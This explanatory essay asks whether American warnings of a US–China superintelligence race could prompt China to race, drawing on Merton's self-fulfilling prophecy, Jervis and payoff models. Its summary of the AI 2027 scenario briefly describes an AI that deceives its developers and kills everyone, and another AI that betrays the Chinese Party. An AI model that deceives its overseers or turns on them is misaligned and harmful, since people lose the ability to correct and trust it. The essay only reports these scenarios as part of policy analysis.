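# Self-fulfilling race narratives in arguments about AI and autocracy

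## The worry and the ideas behind it

In debates about AI, a race narrative is the public claim that the United States and China are racing to build AI at or beyond the human level, and that the winner will dominate. Several widely read American essays of 2024 made this claim and added that the survival of democracy against autocracy was at stake. The best known is *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Critics answer that such warnings could produce the race they describe. In the simplest version, an American writer warns that China will race for superintelligence, the warning spreads, and China, which had not planned to race, starts racing because of it.

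The worry is older than the essays. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) treated the risks of race talk separately from the risks of an actual race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a race for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction". One of his co-authors quotes the phrase in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, and adds that the story could fulfil itself. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), make a similar argument in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Others think the essayists described something already under way. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, traces Chinese state interest in human-level AI to 2018 to 2020, well before the essays appeared.

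### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Writers on the race often treat the two almost as a single goal, because an AGI could do AI research and so speed up its own improvement. If it improved fast enough, a country with a small lead in AGI might have superintelligence while its rival still had nothing comparable. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish and the supply of chips and electricity would still limit progress.

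The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, also means "general-purpose AI" and, as Transformer notes, is less loaded than the English phrase. A Chinese official who uses it may therefore mean a system with many industrial applications, not a machine that outthinks humanity.

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. Suppose the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to keep them from the Chinese military. A planner in Beijing sees this as an attempt to hold back China and spends heavily on domestic chips, which a planner in Washington then takes as evidence of a military buildup. Fear of what the other side could do is enough to start a contest, even if neither planner wants one and both have the facts right. This differs from a self-fulfilling prophecy, which begins with a mistaken belief.

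The American sociologist Robert Merton gave that idea its name and its standard example. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagines the Last National Bank in 1932, which is flourishing and has plenty of liquid assets. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others, and soon the bank really cannot pay. It would have survived if nobody had believed the rumour. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which makes the false conception come true. He adds that the prophet will cite what happened as proof of having been right from the start.

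Merton also gives an example much closer to the present subject, in which two nations come to believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it.

In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. Race warnings can contain both self-fulfilling and suicidal prophecies. An author who writes that China will race, and will win unless America acts, hopes the warning will help prevent a Chinese victory. The critics object to the other prediction, that China will race at all.

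### Two meanings of "race"

Much disagreement about whether China is racing comes from using "race" to mean two different things. One is a race for decisive advantage, in which each state tries to reach superintelligence first to gain lasting dominance. The other is ordinary competition over AI products, markets, chips and military uses, in which states don't believe that one winner takes everything.

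Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, state the assumptions that might lead a government to race for decisive advantage: superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage, and states are rational actors that put survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make such a race extremely dangerous. Without the assumption about military advantage, the reason to race despite almost any risk disappears, and a more familiar rivalry remains. Arbel and Tokson reject that assumption. They argue that AI competition has no finish line because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. In their view, a country could win such a contest for good only by using a temporary lead to disable its rival permanently, through conquest, destruction or the threat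 of annihilation.

American officials have used "race" in both senses. According to Transformer, policy circles under President Biden came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. Under President Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is closer to a target for market share. China's State Council announced in 2017 that the country should become a world leader in AI by 2030, a goal that fits ordinary competition. Someone who points to that goal and says that China is racing, and someone who looks for a Chinese superintelligence project and finds none, may not disagree about the facts.

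Ordinary competition can still be dangerous. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of 62 academic publications, describe the Chinese military as moving toward what it calls "intelligentized warfare". They also distinguish talk of an "AI race" or "AI competition" from talk of an "arms race" or "cold war", which securitises AI by presenting it as a threat to national survival that justifies exceptional measures. Some of the literature they review defends securitising AI on the grounds that most AI has both civilian and military uses, that software is hard to contain within borders, and that states are already spending heavily on military AI. A person can therefore reject the story of a race for decisive advantage and still think that Washington has good reason to watch Chinese AI closely.

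### The loop in four links

Spelled out, the self-fulfilling account has four links:

1. A writer publishes the claim that China is racing, or will race, for superintelligence and that the winner will dominate.
2. The claim changes American policy, or it reaches Chinese readers directly.
3. Chinese decision-makers conclude that they must race.
4. People in Washington cite the Chinese response as proof that the claim was right.

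The warning then circulates again with more authority than before.

A race narrative can be self-fulfilling only if it is wrong, or at least premature, when it is published, and new to some of its readers. The second condition is hard to establish. Transformer reports that American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017 as a reaction to a plan China's State Council released that year. Later essayists joined an argument that Chinese planners had helped to start, and any single essay may have little effect.

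The claim can fulfil itself through American policy only if officials acted differently because of it. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) questions whether belief had that kind of effect in one of Merton's own cases. Merton held that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they believed them intellectually inferior, and that the poor schooling then seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs suspects that the belief was more a rationalisation for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would have changed little. Similarly, officials who want chip restrictions or lighter regulation for other reasons may use the China argument because it is effective. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. If she is right, the claim has some effect even when the people using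 it do not believe it, because it helps pass measures that would otherwise have failed.

This route doesn't require anyone in China to have read the essay, because planners there have to cope with the loss of the chips whether or not they have heard of it. The direct route requires more, because someone has to translate or summarise the text and it has to reach decision-makers or their advisers.

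The argument depends most on the next step, a Chinese decision to race. Chinese leaders would have to accept that superintelligence is possible and fairly near, that the first to hold it would dominate, and that the Americans are seriously trying to build it. They would also have to prefer racing to alternatives such as dismissing the talk as salesmanship, seeking an agreement, or putting the money into factories and hospitals. Neither anger at American policy nor a larger AI budget would be enough. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Yet when they discuss preventive war, they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would also make a Chinese decision to race less likely.

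Washington can claim proof of a race even if no such decision has been made. Biggs insists that a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if reality changes to fit the belief; if the believer merely thinks it has, that is confirmation bias. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. But ordinary competition would also produce strong models from Chinese companies. Such an episode does not complete the self-fulfilling loop, though it may strengthen the American belief and so lead to further measures.

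### A forecast that was correct anyway

Some warnings come true because they were sound. As Biggs points out, banks do fail because they are insolvent, and enemies do attack because they are aggressive. To the people involved, these cases look the same as self-fulfilling ones. Biggs proposes telling them apart by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief did. In his example, police attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. One can usefully ask whether the crowd would have dispersed had the police held back, but not whether it was violent "by nature".

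Whether the race narrative is self-fulfilling depends on what China would have done if nobody had made the claim. If China would have stayed with ordinary competition, the claim was self-fulfilling. If it would have raced anyway, the essayists forecast correctly but had no more influence on the result than astronomers have on Halley's comet, in Merton's comparison. If it would have raced later or on a smaller scale, the claim was partly responsible.

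The counterfactual also improves on Merton's wording, which requires the belief to be false at the outset. It is hard to say what "China's intention" was in 2024, and so whether a belief about it was false, if China's leaders had not made up their minds by then. Biggs allows for such cases by including beliefs that are "arbitrary", meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality.

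Nobody can observe what China would have done without the essays. Economic historians face the same problem when they study bank failures. Biggs describes how they check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks predict its collapse, and consider a self-fulfilling panic plausible only where those do not. For China, the equivalent is to ask how much of its later conduct follows from plans made before the claim. Several such plans existed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a three-year AI plan that four government bodies issued in May 2016, followed by the State Council's plan of July 2017. The Jamestown Foundation adds that Beijing and other local governments had been including AGI in their own initiatives since 2020.

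The essays of 2024 cannot have caused any of this. The early plans are good evidence of a long-standing ambition to lead in AI, but much weaker evidence of a plan for decisive advantage, partly because 通用人工智能 has two meanings. Readers disagree even about recent documents. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is China's national plan for spreading AI applications through industry, services and government. Jamestown finds targets linked to AGI in it, while Transformer finds no reference to AGI.

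The result also depends on which claim one imagines had never been made. The United States imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, so the controls would exist even if the 2024 essays had not been written. If there had been no American race talk since 2017, the controls might not exist, but so much else would be different that any answer would be a guess.

### Who decides in China, and who publishes

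Decisions about AI in China start with the leadership of the Communist Party. Its Politburo, about two dozen senior leaders under Xi Jinping, sometimes holds study sessions on AI at which an expert lectures. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* reports that one session dealt with AI's development and regulation. The Asia Society identifies the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission as the top institution for science policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology has served as the commission's administrative office since March 2023, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026).

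The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the leadership's direction into national plans, such as the 2017 plan and the AI+ Initiative. Among the ministries below it, the National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning and is arguably the most powerful, according to the Asia Society. Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces most of the binding rules. But the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation when the U.S. and China held talks on AI in 2024. Chinese diplomats' statements abroad about a race may therefore reveal little about what the people who allocate computing power think.

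Chinese firms build the models, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to reach AGI. But a chief executive's ambition is not a state decision, in China or in California. The Chinese state can put unusual pressure on companies, partly through small "golden shares" in firms such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Even so, the Party leadership would have to decide to pursue a national race for decisive advantage, and the State Council and the ministries would have to carry it out.

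Chinese press sources need to be read with similar care. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee and Xinhua is the state news agency. Their editors answer to the Party, and a prominent unsigned commentary usually reflects an official line, but a signed article by a professor may be only the professor's opinion. Commercial technology outlets such as 36Kr and QbitAI are also censored, but they depend on readers and advertisers, and they follow American laboratories closely because their audience of engineers and investors wants the news. A translated American essay in one of these outlets shows that the text was available and that an editor expected readers to be interested, but it is almost no evidence of what the leadership thinks.

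Even official talk of a contest is ambiguous. Zeng, a scholar cited by He and Heeks, argues that the Chinese central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. An article in *People's Daily* about technological rivalry may therefore be meant to get provincial governments to spend more quickly.

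## What the 2024 essays said about China

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned about what would follow "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He did not claim that China was already racing for superintelligence. He rated Chinese language models as comparable, at best, to those of second-tier American laboratories, and he thought American firms had bet far more on AI than anyone in China. His case for preparing for a future race mixes forecasts with calls to action.

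### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner starts with military power. A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but he thinks nothing could make up for a lack of superintelligence. A country that had it could run billions of automated scientists and engineers and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and could even let a country find and destroy its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. If AI systems improved themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough. These are forecasts, and he admits that nobody knows the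 limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

He then argued that China could compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version was only two to three times worse on performance per dollar than an equivalent from Nvidia. He acknowledged that nobody knew how many of these chips China could produce. But he expected electricity to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, and in ten years China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

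He thought the American laboratories' lead in algorithms might soon be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But their security was so weak that Chinese spies could steal the key ideas. They might even steal the weights of a finished model, the numbers that store what it has learned, and then China would not need to train its own AGI. This part of the forecast depends on what Americans do, and it leads to his most urgent call to action, to lock down the laboratories before the breakthroughs leak.

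The self-fulfilling account depends on Aschenbrenner's next premise, that the Party will wake up to AGI. He expects it to notice several signs: software engineering starting to become automatic, AI revenue exploding, companies worth $10 trillion, and a growing consensus that AGI is close. He expects the same signs to alert Washington. He cites Google as a precedent, since it looked far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He allows that the Chinese government might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, but he "wouldn't count on it". He writes that Americans should assume they will face an all-out Chinese AGI effort.

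That last sentence turns a forecast into a policy rule. A government that followed that rule would act the same way whether the forecast was right or wrong, and planners in Beijing would see that the United States was already racing.

Aschenbrenner values a lead partly because it would give developers time for safety work. While AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, their developers might need to stop for six months, or divert much of their computing power to research on keeping the systems under control. He thinks a country two years ahead could do this, but a country two months ahead could not. He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful", since either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it in secret. His claim that a lead would make the transition safer is a forecast, but he also calls on the democracies to secure one and use it to enforce safety norms on everyone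 else. If he is right about the value of a lead, American warnings that prompt China to start earlier would make the transition more dangerous by shrinking that lead and leaving less time for safety work.

In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". But he also calls the project the only sane option and argues for it at length, saying that start-ups cannot keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command such a weapon. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis,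 more accurately describes him as someone who "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. Officials can also read such a forecast as a proposal, and a congressional commission recommended an AGI Manhattan Project later that year.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions as of May 2026, Dubach judges that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and Washington had loosened its export controls. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so the assessment of the political predictions could still change. But a government project that did not exist by May 2026 cannot have provoked China by that date, though talk of one might have.

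### The exchange with Dwarkesh Patel

Aschenbrenner knew that people in China would read his essays. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released the same day as the essays, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how he had weighed this. Patel pointed out that Aschenbrenner feared, among other things, China recognizing the importance of AGI, yet was telling the whole world about it.

Aschenbrenner called publishing the essays a tough trade-off and gave two reasons for doing it. He said that to some extent "the cat is out of the bag", because people were already thinking seriously about AGI. He also said that far more people in the democracies needed to start taking it seriously, since a government project would require broad support from both American parties. He hoped more people would read the essays in America than in China.

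In a review of *Situational Awareness*, the writer Richard Hanania reports that Aschenbrenner acknowledged a difficult trade-off and just hoped for more American than Chinese readers. The transcript confirms both points, but Hanania leaves out the two reasons for the decision, which makes it sound more casual than it was.

Aschenbrenner also said he had held similar views a year earlier but had not written them up, partly because the secret was not yet widely enough known. The edited transcript muddles this remark with a double negative, but the unedited transcript of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) makes the meaning clear. He evidently believed that an essay could alert Beijing if it appeared too early, so he and his critics disagree more about timing than about whether the danger exists.

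The claim that the secret was already out is hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview. About five minutes before making it, Aschenbrenner said he was "really uncertain" how seriously China was taking AGI. Near the start, he told Patel that most of the world had not grasped what was coming, and that most of those who had were in their San Francisco circle. If he was right about that, readers in Beijing could still learn something from him.

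Hanania worries less about Xi Jinping reading Aschenbrenner than about American policymakers doing so. He fears they will start treating AI as primarily a matter of national security and lead China to think the same way. His main objection is that counting readers misses this danger. In his view, each influential American reader adds to the risk. Aschenbrenner's stated purpose was to persuade such readers, because there would be no government project without them.

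His other goals needed less publicity than persuading Congress to spend trillions of dollars, which has to be done in public. Hanania suggests that the laboratories could quietly improve their security in case China did launch an espionage campaign, without presenting AI as a contest between nations.

### What losing would mean for the Party

A government can accept second place in most technologies, but it will find this much harder if it expects losing to lead to the overthrow or subordination of its political system. That added harm from losing is the regime stake, and the essays give readers in Beijing good reason to think it is high.

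Aschenbrenner's stated terms for China are fairly mild. Once it was clear that the United States would win the race, it would offer to guarantee noninterference in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits if China accepted limits on the spread of superintelligence and rules on its safety. The Party could stay in power. But by his own account, the winner would by then be able to obliterate a rival's military without taking significant casualties, so China would have no means of holding a later American president to the promise. Speaking to Patel, he said more bluntly that both governments would come to see AI as deciding questions such as "Can the CCP continue existing?"

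Aschenbrenner wants the Party to lose because he fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. Past dictatorships depended on soldiers and police who might one day refuse to obey. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with obedient machines and test every citizen's loyalty with near-perfect lie detection. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks the survival of freedom and democracy is at stake as well. Each side can conclude from the same premises that defeat would be permanent.

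*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful about what would follow an American victory and less reassuring to the Chinese Communist Party. The essay is mostly about the benefits of AI for health, poverty and work, but it also proposes an "entente" of democracies. This coalition would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, expand quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than facing a superior enemy. Amodei credits the term "entente" to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American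 research institute.

Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. To a Chinese Communist, 1991 is the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Accepting the carrot would not make the Party safe either, because Amodei wants democracies to open channels of information that autocracies cannot block. He imagines every citizen carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. Amodei expects change to come gradually from the citizens themselves rather than through invasion, but that may not reassure a ruling party that means to stay in power.

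Other readers have drawn the same conclusion. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes the benefits as an inducement for autocracies to stop competing with democracies, which would then use the same technology against them. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that some people in American policy circles privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He thinks the strategy would harm American security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

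Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which ranks the actors who might misuse AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies second and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He says he feels no animus towards China, but he opposes selling it any chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He argues that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI probably falls within those years. He also wants democracies to have AI that would help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

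Near the end of that discussion, Amodei describes "an even stronger version" of his position, in which the AI age might show that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government, much as the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable. He presents this as a view one could hold and does not quite adopt it. Chinese officials may not dwell on that distinction, since the head of a leading American AI company is discussing whether their system should exist.

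The Chinese Communist Party surely knew already that many Americans would like it out of power. The essays add a way for that to happen, through defeat in AI, and a timeframe of the next few years. In formal models of races, a competitor generally accepts more danger when defeat would be worse. But a frightened government has choices besides racing, such as stopping whoever is ahead.

### Retaliation and a fictional race

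*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one state dominance over all the others. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They conclude that an AGI Manhattan Project would therefore be dangerous for the United States itself. If it succeeded, America's rivals would be at its mercy, and if the Americans lost control of their AI, those rivals might die with everyone else. China would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it finished, first by spying and cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. A project that large would be difficult to hide or defend.

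The three authors call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each superpower would hold back from a bid for monopoly because it expected the other to sabotage the attempt. They still want the United States to compete in AI chips and military uses, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They disagree with Aschenbrenner about how China would behave if it were losing. He recognises that it might launch a last-ditch attack, and thinks a clear American lead followed by a generous offer would prevent one. They think trying to build that lead could provoke the attack. If they are right, race talk can be dangerous even if it never persuades China to race, because a government that believes the story but doubts it can win has reason to sabotage its rival.

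*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, turns the argument into a month-by-month story. China's leader, who has been wary of a big push on AI, commits to one in 2026 after hawks in his party warn him about the race. He brings the country's AI research under central control, and early in 2027 his spies steal the weights of the best American model. When the Americans find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them, fear of China helps persuade them to keep going. In one ending the AI kills everyone. In the other the Americans slow down and regain control, and the Party later falls in a bloodless coup after its own AI betrays it. The Party survives neither ending, which a reader in Beijing would notice even though the scenario is meant as a prediction and not as advice.

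### Would China have woken up anyway?

The best defence of the essays is that they could not have mattered much. Progress in AI is public, and anyone in Beijing can try the products or read about the data centres and the revenue. Aschenbrenner expected this evidence to alert the Party as surely as it alerted Washington. If he is right, keeping quiet would have left Americans unprepared without keeping China unaware. The State Council's 2017 AI plan gives this view some support.

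Patel doubted that the message would be so obvious. He asked why a 60-year-old Party bureaucrat would look at a better version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and decide to redirect a whole country's energy into data centres. Plenty of businesses, he argued, have revenues of $100 billion without worrying heads of state. Aschenbrenner agreed that this was "a really key question" and pointed to Covid. In February 2020 most people ignored the exponential growth in cases, and a few weeks later governments took measures that had seemed unthinkable.

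Hanania reads the Covid example differently. He thinks officials during the pandemic mostly copied their peers, and finds it plausible that Western countries accepted lockdowns more easily because China had gone first. Political scientists call this a "logic of appropriateness", in contrast to a "logic of consequences", in which a state works out for itself what would best serve its aims. Hanania thinks China usually follows Western cues. His main evidence is that China passed up the chance to pursue genetic enhancement, although some Western supporters of the technology had predicted that a pragmatic China would breed super-intelligent children and overtake everyone else. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced gene-edited babies, Western ethicists were outraged and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

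The analogy shows that the Party does not automatically pursue a powerful technology, but it applies only partly to AI. A state that bred cleverer children would wait decades for any advantage, while it can use a better AI model at once. With AI, China also influenced the United States first, since China's 2017 AI plan helped set off American talk of a race.

Hanania's point about time is stronger. If superintelligence was only two or three years away, as Aschenbrenner believed, China would have to wake up very soon for its effort to matter. "They've slept this long," Hanania writes, and he asks why they wouldn't sleep a little longer. The defence shows at most that China would wake up eventually, and an essay could still make that happen sooner. Aschenbrenner himself told Patel that it "matters a lot" whether governments start taking superintelligence seriously once AI is already improving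 itself or two years earlier. He also thought America needed a two-year lead for safety, so by his own reasoning a warning that woke China one year sooner could use up half of that lead.

The defence also conflates the idea that AI can write software with the idea that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the others. A new model demonstrates the first but not the second, and a government that knew only the first might well respond by putting AI into its factories. The second is an inference that the essays spelled out. Chinese strategists could certainly have reached it on their own, but they would not have had to conclude it from the products alone.

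Chinese documents from before June 2024 that already describe AI as a contest for lasting dominance would suggest that the essays contained nothing new to Chinese officials. When officials and their advisers explain later decisions, references to American models and their capabilities would support the essays' defenders, while references to talk of a Manhattan Project or to the chip restrictions would support the critics. The timing of a decision is weaker evidence, because models have improved and warnings have multiplied since 2024, so a Chinese decision made in 2025 or 2026 would follow both.

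The Japanese, French and Indian governments saw the same AI progress as the Chinese government, but Americans did not call them the enemy. If China starts a crash programme for superintelligence and none of them does, that progress cannot fully explain China's decision. It would still be unclear how much the essays contributed, since China has more money and engineers than most countries and was America's rival long before anyone wrote about AGI.

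China might also not react that way. By Dubach's count, many of the technical developments Aschenbrenner expected have arrived or are on course, so his forecast of a Chinese awakening can now be tested. If the Party has seen the progress and heard the warnings but still competes only in the ordinary way, then Aschenbrenner was wrong about what would wake it, and his critics overestimated how easily an American essay could.

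## How a belief in a race can start one

Suppose leaders in Washington and Beijing must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Higher scores mean outcomes a government likes more. If both hold back, each gets 4. A state that races alone gets 3, because it wins but spends heavily and takes risks it would rather avoid. If both race, each gets 2. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Both governments like mutual restraint best, so each would race only out of fear that the other will.

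Let p be the probability Chinese leaders assign to the United States holding back. If China holds back, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 4p. If it races, it averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3. The threshold is above one half because holding back against a racing rival loses 2 points (0 instead of 2), while racing against a restrained rival loses only 1 (3 instead of 4).

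Suppose Chinese leaders are 80 percent confident that the United States will hold back. Their expected payoff is 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so they hold back. Then they hear influential Americans call for an all-out programme, and their confidence falls to 60 percent. The expected payoffs become 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so they race, even though neither American conduct nor their own preferences have changed. If American leaders respond in kind, each side gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had held back, and those who warned that China would race can claim they were right.

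If Chinese leaders expect defeat to bring down their political system, being left behind might be worth −4 instead of 0. The average payoff from holding back is then 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4. This beats the 2 + p from racing only when p exceeds 6/7, about 86 percent. Leaders who are 80 percent confident of American restraint will therefore race, even though their view of American intentions hasn't worsened. An essay can thus push China towards racing in two ways, by making an American programme look more likely and by making defeat look worse.

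The last case uses the original scores, except that the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. If the United States holds back, China gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the United States races, China gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for China in both cases, so p no longer matters. American leaders reason the same way, and both countries race although both would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman call the original game, in which each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do so, a trust dilemma.

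| Outcome for one state | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma with regime stake | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Holding back pays if p exceeds | 2/3 | 6/7 | never |

Talk about the other side's intentions can start or prevent a race in the trust dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk would matter only if it changed the scores, for instance by convincing leaders that winning alone is too dangerous to be worth 5.

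### Whether to warn or reassure

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out two explanations of war in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the spiral model and the deterrence model. In both, according to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, war results when governments adopt dangerous policies because they wrongly expect the other side to comply. In the spiral model, a government threatens a rival that is mainly afraid, and the rival takes the threat as proof of hostility and arms itself. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to a rival that is mainly ambitious, and the rival takes them as weakness. The standard examples are the First World War for spirals and the Second for failed deterrence.

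The two models imply opposite conclusions about race warnings. If China is mainly afraid, loud American warnings and a crash programme will increase its fear, so Washington should reassure it instead. If China is looking for an opening, warnings are useful because they lead Americans to prepare, and visible preparation may deter China.

The trust dilemma fits the spiral model well. The deterrence model requires a China that would race against a passive America but give up against a committed one. The prisoner's dilemma does not fit it, because there China races even against a determined opponent. Suppose instead that China values racing alone at 5, mutual restraint at 4, and being left behind at 0, and that a joint race is dangerous enough to be worth −1. If p is the probability China assigns to America holding back, racing averages 6p − 1 and holding back averages 4p, so China races only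 if p is above 1/2. A show of American determination, which could start a race in the trust dilemma, prevents one here by lowering p. Aschenbrenner hopes that China would accept terms once it was clearly losing, which requires Chinese leaders to reason roughly this way.

Jervis's spirals begin with a misreading, but other spirals can start without one. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and defines it as any conflict that feeds itself. One of Van Evera's three types comes from the security dilemma, and better information about American motives might not stop that kind.

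### A third party who wants a hawkish policy

Essayists do not control computing clusters or armies, but the economists Baliga and Sjöström show in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) how someone who can only talk might still set off a conflict. One of their examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

The model has two leaders, who each choose a hawkish action (here, racing) or a dovish one (holding back). Each leader knows what racing would cost his own side, but not what it would cost the other. The trust dilemma above fits this model if racing costs 2, racing alone brings a benefit of 1, and being left behind does damage of 4, all measured from the outcome in which both hold back. A leader whose cost is below 1 is a committed hawk and races whatever the other does, while one whose cost is above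 4 is a committed dove and never races. A leader whose cost is in between races only if he thinks the other side is likely enough to race.

*The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), also by Baliga and Sjöström, uses a simpler version of the model to show how fear spreads among these undecided leaders. Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 5, so 20 percent of possible leaders are committed hawks. A leader with a cost of 1.5 would prefer peace, but a 20 percent chance of facing a hawk is enough to make him race. The same chance is enough for other leaders with similar costs, which brings the share who race to 32 percent. This frightens leaders with slightly higher costs, and the fear spreads until half of all possible leaders race. If the regime stake doubles the damage from being left behind to 8, there are no committed doves to stop the spread, and everyone races.

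Baliga and Sjöström then add an "extremist" in country A, who is known to want his own leader to be hawkish and the other side to be dovish. He knows how reluctant his leader is to be hawkish, but all he can do is make a public statement, which requires no sacrifice from him. They show that he will make a hawkish statement only when his leader is wavering and would become hawkish if frightened. If his leader were already a hawk, or too dovish to be moved, provoking the other side would achieve nothing. The leader of country B understands this, so he concludes from a hawkish statement that A is about to race, and he races too unless he is a committed dove. A's leader foresees this and races as well.

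With the illustrative costs used above, the chance that B races is 50 percent without an extremist and 80 percent after an extremist makes a hawkish statement. If the extremist stays silent, the chance still rises to about 58 percent, because his silence may mean that his leader is already a hawk. Overall, the extremist's presence lowers the chance that both countries hold back from 25 percent to about 13 percent.

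Both leaders would be better off if they both ignored the provocateur, but neither can safely do so alone, because each expects the other to react. A leader who fears looking weak at home has a further reason to answer a provocation. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 presidential election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis.

The result depends on several assumptions:

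- **Each side must become more willing to race when it expects the other to race.** If toughness makes the other side back down, as in the deterrence model, a hawkish extremist has no influence. He would always choose whatever statement was most likely to make B back down, so his words would tell B nothing about A's leader.
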